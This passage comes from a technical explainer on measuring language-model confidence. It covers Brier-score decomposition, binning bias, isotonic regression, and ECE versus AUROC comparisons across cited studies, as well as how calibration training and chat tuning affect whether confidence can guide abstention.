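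The reversal affects the Brier score only through the reliability term, which rises from 0.169 to 0.228. This is fair in the sense that someone who knew the scores were reversed could use them just as well as before. But a system that withholds its least confident answers would withhold its best ones, so an evaluator should always report AUROC or a reliability diagram alongside resolution.

The two measures also respond differently to the base rate. If each wrong answer in the example appeared ten times, T's AUROC would stay at 0.823, but its resolution would fall from 0.088 to 0.022. Part of the fall occurs because resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which shrinks from 0.240 to 0.113. Dividing resolution by uncertainty doesn't remove the effect, because the ratio also falls, from 37% to 19%. Resolution is therefore safer for comparing channels on the same answers than for comparing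 models with different accuracies.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of confidence after recalibration. T's recalibrated scores range from 0.167 to 0.875, while V's are 0.5 and 0.7. Because variance squares each score's distance from the mean, a group of answers that is almost all right or almost all wrong adds much more to resolution than one that is slightly better than average. AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs and does not give such groups extra weight.

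### Bins change the answer

Murphy's formula is exact if every group contains a single confidence value. Token confidence can take thousands of values, so evaluators usually put nearby values in one bin and use the bin's mean confidence as *p*ₖ. The three terms then may not add up to the Brier score.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that, for the terms to add up exactly to the Brier score, they must also include the variance of confidence within each bin, minus twice the covariance between confidence and correctness within it. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual, the sum of the three usual terms exceeded the true Brier score by as much as 25% when there were few bins.

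With ten equal-width bins, T's scores of 0.99 and 0.95 share a bin, and its terms become 0.165 − 0.080 + 0.24 = 0.324, compared with a true score of 0.322. Stephenson and colleagues add this small difference to resolution, while Siegert's method, which uses score differences, includes it in reliability.

Five equal-width bins distort the result far more. All of T's scores lie between 0.8 and 1, so they fall into one bin and T's resolution becomes zero. V's two scores stay in separate bins, so its resolution remains 0.010. V now appears to be the more informative channel, but only because the bins are too wide to separate T's scores. This can easily happen with real data, because models' confidence scores often cluster near the top of the scale.

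### Small groups create resolution by chance

Narrower bins, or no bins, cause the opposite problem. A group's measured accuracy varies by chance, especially in small groups. Resolution squares the distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate, so lucky and unlucky groups both increase it.

We can calculate how much resolution to expect from a channel that carries no information. If all *K* groups have the same true accuracy *b*, the measured accuracy of group *k* has a variance of *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*ₖ. Weighting each group by *n*ₖ/*N* cancels the group size, so each contributes *b*(1 − *b*)/*N*. One such amount drops out because we measure distances from the sample's own base rate. The expected resolution is therefore

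$$\frac{(K-1)\,b(1-b)}{N}.$$

The table applies this to 500 answers with a base rate of 0.6.

| Distinct confidence values | Resolution expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.240 |

In the last row every answer has its own score, so each group has one answer and an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. "Recalibration" then just replaces the confidence with the label. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that resolution in this case equals the uncertainty term and reliability equals the Brier score, whether the channel is excellent or random. Adding a different tiny decimal to each of V's 20 scores would raise its resolution from 0.010 to 0.240, well above T's.

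The problem especially inflates the resolution of token confidence, which rarely repeats a value. On Merdjanovska and colleagues' 872 movie-review sentences, Qwen3-32B stated eight distinct confidence values. An uninformative channel with eight values would get a resolution of 0.8% of the uncertainty term by chance alone. Confidence computed from digit probabilities took 630 distinct values, which would raise that figure to 72%.

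Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the usual estimate of reliability is too high on average, and that the estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. It is too low when the groups are almost pure, because their accuracies then hardly vary by luck while the sample's base rate still does. Ferro and Fricker also proved that no unbiased version exists, but they proposed one with smaller biases:

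$$\mathrm{RES}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathrm{RES} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,a_k(1-a_k) + \frac{b(1-b)}{N-1}$$

The sum estimates the noise in the group accuracies, and the last term allows for noise in the base rate. The formula fails for groups of one answer, because we can't estimate how much a group's accuracy varies from a single label.

In the worked example, the correction lowers T's resolution from 0.088 to 0.073 and V's from 0.010 to −0.003. A true resolution cannot be negative, so the 20 answers give no sign that V's two groups really differ in accuracy. The simple formula supports the same conclusion, because chance alone would give a channel with two values a resolution of 0.012 here, more than V's uncorrected 0.010. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives formulas for error bars.

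### Letting isotonic regression choose the groups

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose a way to avoid choosing bins. They assume that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, and let the data decide which scores to combine. The method is isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve:

1. Put each distinct confidence value in its own group and compute the group's accuracy.
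2. Sort the groups from the lowest confidence to the highest.
3. If a group is less accurate than the one just below it, merge the two and compute their joint accuracy.
4. Repeat until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.

Each answer's recalibrated confidence is the accuracy of its final group. Siegert's score differences then give a miscalibration term in place of reliability and a discrimination term in place of resolution. The decomposition is exact, and neither term can be negative. If accuracy already rises with confidence, as it does for V and T, the method merges no groups and gives Murphy's values, so their resolutions remain 0.010 and 0.088.

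Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the method on 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. For one forecasting method, switching between 9, 10 and 11 bins changed the reliability diagram drastically. The isotonic version doesn't require choosing a number of bins. The table shows its results for all four forecasting methods. The last column is the Brier score minus miscalibration.

| Forecast | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier if recalibrated |
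|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The uncertainty term was 0.244, so the raw ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast. But the raw ensemble had the second-highest discrimination, much like T. The corrected ensemble had a better Brier score but lower discrimination, so the correction removed some information along with the miscalibration.

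Isotonic regression also lets us compare channels A and B, which give each of the 20 answers its own score. Murphy's formula without binning would give both a resolution of 0.240. The isotonic version gives A 0.194 and B 0.154, so it favours A, whereas AURC favoured B and AUROC was equal for the two. After isotonic regression merges scores, A has 13 answers with a confidence of 0.92 and seven with 0. B has nine with 1, four with 0 and seven with 0.43, which gives little information about whether those seven are correct.

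The method sharply reduces the effect of chance but does not eliminate it. By a standard result on isotonic regression with random data, 500 distinct, uninformative scores would have an expected discrimination of about 0.003 at a base rate of 0.6, which is less than ten fixed groups would produce and far below the 0.240 without merging. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns more generally that splitting an observed score overstates what recalibration can achieve, so a test on held-out answers is still needed.

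The method's assumptions also limit it. If the ranking is reversed, as in the modified T, the method merges all 20 answers into one group and gives a discrimination of zero. That result is usually what a developer wants to know, but it would also hide a more complicated relationship, such as accuracy that peaks at moderate confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues' uncertainty bands assume that cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so the bands would be too narrow if an evaluator treated several answers to one question as separate cases.

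Researchers have begun to use this version with language models. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses the miscalibration term to avoid the weaknesses of binned calibration errors. The split also works with other scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies it to solar-flare forecasts under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

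### Three channels on 842 questions

The most direct comparison of resolution between language-model channels is Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six question sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. They call each of the 30 combinations of model and question set a cell.

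For verbalized confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed rule turned the label into a probability. For sampling agreement, the researchers drew ten answers per question and measured how much the answers agreed. The third channel was a probe that read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether they would be right.

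Before running the study, Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampling agreement would have the best ECE, followed by the probe and then verbalized confidence. Their planned test found no clear difference in ECE. The table shows the matched comparison on the 842 test questions (from ten cells) with scores from all three channels. ECE uses 15 bins, and the other terms use 10.

| Channel | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
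|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the channels by resolution or Brier score gives the order the researchers predicted, while ranking them by ECE gives the reverse. Sampling agreement has the worst calibration, but its reliability term is only 0.006 higher than that of verbalized confidence. Its resolution is 0.032 higher, which more than offsets this in the Brier score.

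The base rate of 0.2815 gives an uncertainty term of 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023, which we can use to check the figures. With unrounded terms, the decomposition gives Brier scores of 0.1724 for verbalized confidence, 0.1529 for the probe and 0.1466 for sampling agreement, compared with reported scores of 0.1713, 0.1524 and 0.1465. Binning typically produces differences of this size, about 0.001 or less, and they are too small to affect the order. Chance is unlikely to explain the resolution values, because with ten bins and 842 answers an uninformative channel would have a resolution of only about 0.002. That figure doesn't show how precisely the data measure the gaps between channels, and the comparison has no confidence intervals for them.

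ECE also depends on the number of bins here. With 10 bins instead of 15, the probe's ECE falls from 0.050 to 0.034, close to the 0.033 for verbalized confidence.

The low ECE of verbalized confidence is little evidence that the confidence the models originally stated was well calibrated, because the researchers recalibrated the signals separately in each cell. In nine of the ten cells, recalibrated verbalized confidence never exceeded 0.5. It stayed close to the base rate, as V does in the worked example, so it avoided large calibration errors without separating correct answers from incorrect ones well. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of 15,000 responses gave at least 90. Without recalibration, those numbers would almost certainly have been badly overconfident.

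Recalibrating by cell also affects resolution, because it gives each channel information about the cell's accuracy. This is another form of the pooling problem that can inflate AUROC. Suppose half the questions came from a cell with 10% accuracy and half from one with 46%. Giving every answer its cell's accuracy as confidence would produce a resolution of 0.032, as much as verbalized confidence achieved, without any information about individual answers. Differences this large are realistic, as accuracy ranged from 13% to 59% among five of the mathematics cells. Recalibration also raised the correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe, pooled over cells, from 0.09 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between cells.

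This helped all three channels, so it is harder to use it to explain the gap between them. The higher resolution of sampling agreement probably reflects some real information about which answers within a cell are right. Computing resolution separately within each cell would test this, but with about 84 questions per cell and ten bins, chance alone could add around 0.02 to the measured resolution, so the test would need the isotonic version or a bias correction.

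Verbalized confidence might also have had quite different resolution in a format other than labels. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a label, and as a decision to answer or pass, and the correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Sampling agreement took about ten times as much computation as verbalized confidence.

All the models came from one family, and the matched questions covered only a third of the cells. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gives some support to the results for the probe and verbalized confidence, since it found lower resolution for stated confidence than for a probe in models from two families. But neither comparison included token probabilities, so neither shows whether real token confidence has T's advantage in resolution.

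## Recognising a calibrated channel that cannot guide abstention

In Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's comparison, recalibrated verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Channel V is a more extreme case, with an ECE of zero but scores that are of little use for abstention. An evaluator who looks only at calibration would still choose V.

### Calibrated scores near the base rate

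If a channel is calibrated, the spread of its scores determines its AUROC. Suppose we draw two answers at random and the first has the higher confidence, *c* against *c*′. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is *c*(1 − *c*′). The chance of the reverse is *c*′(1 − *c*). The first exceeds the second by exactly *c* − *c*′, so two answers with similar confidence are almost as likely to be in the wrong order as in the right one. Averaging over all pairs gives

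$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4\,b(1-b)},$$

where *D* is the average difference in confidence between two random answers and *b* is the base rate. Half of V's pairs have different scores, and those scores are 0.2 apart, so *D* is 0.1. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.1/0.96 = 0.604, the same AUROC that we found by counting pairs.

The formula applies only to calibrated scores. T's raw scores are closer together than V's, with a *D* of 0.06, but they rank the answers much better. When we replace each raw score with the accuracy of its group, *D* rises to 0.31 and the formula gives T's AUROC of 0.823. Recalibration therefore spreads out the scores of an informative channel and moves those of an uninformative one towards the base rate.

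### Recalibrating a weak signal

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four answer options. After each answer, they used a separate prompt to ask the model to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They used another 1,000 questions to recalibrate the scores, with isotonic regression for stated confidence and a single temperature for token confidence.

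| Model | ECE: stated, raw | ECE: stated, recalibrated | ECE: token, recalibrated | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

(The accompanying text gives the range of recalibrated ECEs as 0.005 to 0.032, which leaves out GPT-4o's 0.001.)

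After recalibration, in all four models, stated confidence has the lower ECE and token confidence has the higher AUROC. The ECE comparison is tilted towards stated confidence, because its isotonic regression can fit a much more flexible curve than the single temperature used for token confidence. But no choice of mapping would fix stated confidence's poor ranking of answers. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so Gemma's stated confidence is not clearly better than chance, but the AUROC gaps between the two channels are too large to be noise.

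GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. If its confidence scores were perfectly calibrated and kept these AUROCs, the stated confidence of two random answers would differ by only 4 percentage points on average, compared with 23 points for token confidence. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore do little to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

These figures are slightly uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected by recalibration, but isotonic regression can change it by merging several labels into one value, which creates ties. Their main text also gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token confidence, while the table gives 0.746. The higher figure would widen the gap.

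Other methods have a similar effect without fitting a curve to each score. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that methods based on temperature scaling tended to yield temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions and brought it closer to average accuracy. ECE became competitive, but AUROC remained unsatisfactory. The high temperatures probably didn't cause the poor ranking, since Kumaran and colleagues' best temperatures were also high (4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma), and their token confidence still ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Temperature scaling can correct average confidence, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

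*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes the same compression in a system that checks whether a model's medical reasoning is consistent. The check lowered ECE, but AUROC fell by 0.018 to 0.064 on three of four data sets. It reduced confidence in right answers with inconsistent reasoning and left confidence high in wrong answers with consistent reasoning. The data sets were small, so these falls could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the check improved the ranking.

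The loss can be much larger. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the SteerConf method achieved a low ECE on one benchmark by clustering its scores near the average accuracy. Its AUROC was about 0.70 with both models tested. The study's own training method reached 0.926 and 0.884 on the same benchmark, so the images and questions contained information that SteerConf's scores did not reflect.

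### Training on a calibration reward

ECE can also fall during training without any change in the model's stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it appears better calibrated whenever it becomes more accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns about this effect in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

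Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version of the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The other was trained with RLCR, which also penalises the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and correctness. The table also shows two other channels for the model trained on correctness alone.

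| Model and channel | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37, but its AUROC fell to chance. After training, its ECE and Brier score both equal the 37% error rate, as we would expect if the model stated 100% almost every time. The linear probe has a much lower ECE, but its Brier score is no better than the 0.233 that a constant confidence of 0.63 would score.

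RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC. To see what its reward encourages, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

Under the RLCR reward, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Stating the same confidence for every question is not optimal if that probability differs between questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the reward directly to abstention. Suppose a system answers whenever its confidence reaches a threshold *t*, gaining 1 − *t* for a right answer and losing *t* for a wrong one. The RLCR reward is then exactly twice the system's score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. RLCR therefore rewards useful discrimination.

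But a model can earn much of the reward without learning to discriminate. On the 20 answers in the worked example, a constant confidence of 0.95 earns an average reward of 0.238, and a constant confidence of 0.6 earns 0.360. V earns 0.370, and a perfectly recalibrated T earns 0.448. Lowering the constant therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.238 to 0.448.

Something like this appears to have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, where RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model mostly stated a few high confidence values from the start, and reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states. Wang and colleagues prove that the update to each value shrinks in proportion as the model states it less often. If a model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples, the combined updates to all its confidence values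 are at most 2% of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards. The model may therefore take very long to learn when to state 20%.

After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had barely learned which set of questions was harder, let alone which individual answers were wrong.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why AUROC rose in one and not in the other. Damani and colleagues started with a base model, while Wang and colleagues started with one that had already been trained to reason. The questions also differed. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each HotpotQA question, in equal proportions. A model can learn to lower its confidence when evidence is missing, which is probably easier than spotting a mistake in a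 mathematical argument. But RLCR still had an average AUROC of 0.68 over six other data sets, so the missing paragraphs can't explain the whole improvement.

Wang and colleagues propose adding a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model also learns to state low confidence. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this improved both calibration and discrimination. The result fits their explanation, but the extra stage also trains the model directly on which of its responses were wrong, which could also explain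 the improvement.

### What stated confidence may be measuring

Stated confidence may predict a model's behaviour even when it has little to do with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues asked their models the same 1,000 questions again, this time with a fifth option to abstain, and tested whether confidence from the first round predicted abstention. In all four models, stated confidence improved the prediction even after accounting for token confidence, question difficulty and other features of the question. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised pseudo-R², a measure of how well the statistical model fits, from 0.153 to 0.215.

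The models' choices did not remove errors very efficiently. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, which lowered the error rate among its answers only from 36.3% to 30.9%. It gave 63% fewer wrong answers, but also 53% fewer right ones.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguished high from low token confidence, then pushed the activations along it while the model answered. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This internal signal strongly affects whether the model answers but is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

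In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer and rate their confidence without knowing that they would later be offered a choice to abstain. A later prompt showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each channel, Kumaran computed one AUROC for predicting this decision and another for predicting correctness. With confidence labels, the AUROC for the decision was higher by 0.05 to 0.26 across four models and two data sets, with a median gap of 0.13. For token confidence, the median gap was only 0.02.

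Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to stand behind its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. But confidence predicting abstention better than correctness is not enough to establish this. If a model stated V's confidences and later abstained on every answer that received 0.5, V would predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.604. That is a gap of 0.396, even though V is only a weak estimate of correctness.

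Kumaran tests this alternative by removing the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token confidence. The remainder still predicted the later decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In two Gemma models, the internal state just after the answer also contained information about the later decision, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something other than information about correctness, but it's less clear what that is. A model might have a separate sense of readiness, or it might base both the stated number and the decision on the same faulty estimate of correctness, so that errors in the estimate affect both.

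Showing that a model abstains when its stated confidence is low is not evidence that the confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The model may simply be acting consistently with the confidence it states. Testing whether abstention removes wrong answers requires correctness labels.

### How many right answers abstention costs

Yona and colleagues use a simulation to show that removing errors with a calibrated signal can mean discarding many right answers. They generated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, and drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They chose the distributions to match a reliability diagram from Nakkiran and colleagues, then used isotonic regression to make the scores almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. To reduce wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the system had to discard 52% of its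 right answers.

The 5% here is generalized risk, the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly. About 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. If we instead require an error rate of 5% among the answers given, the system must discard about 97% of its right answers under the same distributions.

The result could depend on the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose, so we can try others with the same AUROC and base rate. The table shows the share of right answers lost under each version of the 5% target. The last two rows give the best and worst possible cases for any calibrated channel, if the system can choose at random among tied answers.

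| Shape of the scores | Wrong answers are 5% of all questions | Wrong answers are 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues' simulation | 52% | 97% |
| Two normal curves of equal width | 52% | 94% |
| Best case | 38% | 50% |
| Worst case | 66% | 100% |

For the first target, the best case is a channel with only two scores, about 0.90 and 0.59. The worst case has scores of 0.84 and 0. It gives 42% of the errors a score of 0, so the system can remove them without losing any right answers. But the remaining errors get the same score as the right answers, so no threshold can bring the error rate among the answers kept below 16%.

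The main conclusion therefore holds regardless of the simulated distributions: meeting even the looser target with a calibrated channel whose AUROC is 0.71 requires discarding more than a third of the right answers. The exact share discarded varies with the distributions, especially for the stricter target, which only the most confident answers can meet. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors removed and right answers lost, since neither ECE nor AUROC shows it.

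The simulation also doesn't show how high AUROC can get. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, their simulation still loses about 28% of the right answers, and the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or above. They conjecture that models may lack the information needed to do much better. Published results can't prove such a limit, because a better method might extract more from the same model. *Just how sure are you?* reports an AUROC of 0.926 on medical images, which shows that some tasks allow much better discrimination. On another set in that study, where accuracy was about 20%, every method's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51.

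### What calibration is still good for

A calibrated channel can be useful even if it can't pick out errors. If 100 answers each have a calibrated confidence of 0.7, we expect about 70 to be right. If their errors are independent, the number will usually be between 61 and 79. This estimate may be enough to decide whether a batch needs a human check or whether to use a different model.

V can also prevent a bad decision about the whole batch. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses four, so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds 0.8. V's confidence never reaches 0.8, so a system using it abstains on all 20 questions and scores zero. T's raw scores are all above 0.8, so a system using them answers everything, gaining 12 points and losing 32, for a net score of −20. V can't identify which questions to answer, but it correctly indicates that the answers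 as a whole are too unreliable to be worth giving.

These uses depend on the new questions resembling those on which the channel was calibrated. Otherwise, the channel can overstate accuracy. When the model that Wang and colleagues trained moved to a much harder set of questions, its average confidence hardly fell, and a constant equal to the old base rate would not have fallen at all.

Calibrated confidence also lets a reader see how little is known. Yona and colleagues consider a group of answers that each have a 60% chance of being right. A system that must avoid errors has to withhold all of them, including the 60% that are right. A system that can express uncertainty can instead give them as possibilities to check. A calibrated channel can therefore be useful even if it cannot guide abstention. Discrimination is still needed, because, as Yona and colleagues point out, a reader cannot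 tell which answers to check first if the model hedges them all equally.

One proposal is to match the wording of each answer to the model's internal confidence, so that "I'm not sure" means the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is easier than separating truth from error, because the wording only has to match the model's own state. But if the internal confidence is bad at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, wording that matches it perfectly will be too.

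### Checking for the problem

The following checks should use held-out answers, after recalibrating the channel on separate ones.

- **A narrow histogram.** If the recalibrated scores cluster around the base rate, the channel has little information about individual answers. The average difference *D* makes this precise. It is 0.10 for V and 0.31 for T. Raw histograms can mislead, because T's raw scores are tightly clustered and random scores can be widely spread.
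- **No gain over a constant.** The channel should have a clearly better Brier score than a constant equal to the base rate. V's is barely better, while recalibrated T's is much better. Damani and colleagues' linear probe fails this check despite its fairly low ECE.
- **A flat risk–coverage curve.** If abstaining on half the questions hardly changes the error rate on the rest, the channel can't guide abstention. V lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%. T lowers it to about 17%, if the system chooses at random among tied answers.

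When a new prompt or training method lowers ECE, the evaluator should also check whether AUROC rose. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for this reason. Judging by ECE alone can even favour noise. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, random scores had a lower ECE than token probability.

All of these checks can give a false pass if the evaluator pools easy and hard data sets, for the same reason that pooling can inflate AUROC. If the deployed system will receive only one kind of question, the checks have to use that kind alone.

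## Using a channel that ranks well but is miscalibrated

Channel T has the opposite problem to V. It ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.823, but its scores are far too high. If a developer wants at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong, a system with a calibrated channel could answer whenever confidence is at least 0.9, and the developer would need no labelled data to set that threshold. With T, the same threshold lets through 14 answers, three of them wrong, an error rate of 21.4%. T's ranking is still useful, but the developer needs labelled answers to find out how often answers with a given score are correct.

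### Chat models that rank better than they calibrate

Token confidence in chat models often ranks answers well but is miscalibrated. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice data sets, with up to 6,000 questions from each. They asked for only the letter of the answer and used that letter's probability as the confidence. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models ranked their answers better but were not better calibrated.

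An earlier version of the study, from October 2024, covers 14 models, 12 of which are among the final 15. Its averages over the five data sets include the following.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

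Of the 14 models, Falcon 7B had the lowest AUROC and GPT-4 Turbo the highest. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, but equally accurate models can have very different AUROCs, as SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Plaut and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each data set before averaging, so differences in difficulty between data sets can't have inflated these values.

AUROC also depended on the type of question. The models were about as accurate on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, as on HellaSwag, but their average AUROC was only 0.579 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.678 on HellaSwag. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777 on WinoGrande.

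Plaut and colleagues expect ranking, but not calibration, to keep improving as models become more capable. The evidence that calibration won't improve is weak. In the 15-model version, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, but with so few models an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.56 to 0.46. The Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than Llama 3 models with similar accuracy, so changes in training can improve calibration without improving accuracy.

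### Does preference tuning damage the ranking too?

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model with instruction tuning and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. An AUROC of 0.8 in a chat model does show that much of the information is still there. It doesn't show how much was lost, because they tested only tuned models. (Many of the base models would not answer in the required format.)

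Tian and colleagues compared Llama-70B's probabilities before and after RLHF, and report that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and a measure they call AUC. Their AUC is the area under a curve of selective accuracy against coverage, like the AUARC computed earlier for V and T, rather than AUROC. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a lower AUC after RLHF could reflect a worse ranking, more wrong answers, or both.

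The same distinction affects that study's best-known result, that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their own probabilities. The researchers estimated those probabilities from ten samples per question, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. The table shows the TriviaQA results for the prompt that asks for one guess and its probability.

| Model | ECE: agreement | ECE: stated | AUC: agreement | AUC: stated |
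|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in all five models but the higher AUC in only two. Across the 15 combinations of model and data set, it has the lower ECE in 12 and the higher AUC in eight. A developer who chose stated confidence for its ECE would often have got a worse trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The AUC comparison also reflects differences in the answers being ranked, because the agreement method returns the most common of ten answers, while stated confidence applies to a single response.

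Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated two causes of the miscalibration, instruction tuning and the chat template, which marks text as coming from the user or the model. They found that tuning harms calibration and that the template makes it worse, because models are significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. This "ownership bias" would preserve the ranking if it raised all scores by the same increasing function, but would harm it if it raised confidence more for some wrong answers than for right ones. Measuring calibration error alone can't show which of these happened.

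An early study found that one temperature adjustment corrected most of a tuned model's miscalibration. That doesn't show that the model's confidences rank its answers well either, because confidences can have a low ECE after recalibration and still rank answers poorly, as did the stated confidences that Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated.

Tuning therefore often damages the scale of token probabilities, but it is unclear how much it damages the ranking. To find out, researchers could compute AUROC for a base model and its tuned version on the same questions, one data set at a time. Because tuning also changes the answers, they should also have both models score one fixed set of answers. Otherwise, a change in AUROC might only mean that the tuned model's mistakes are easier or harder to detect.

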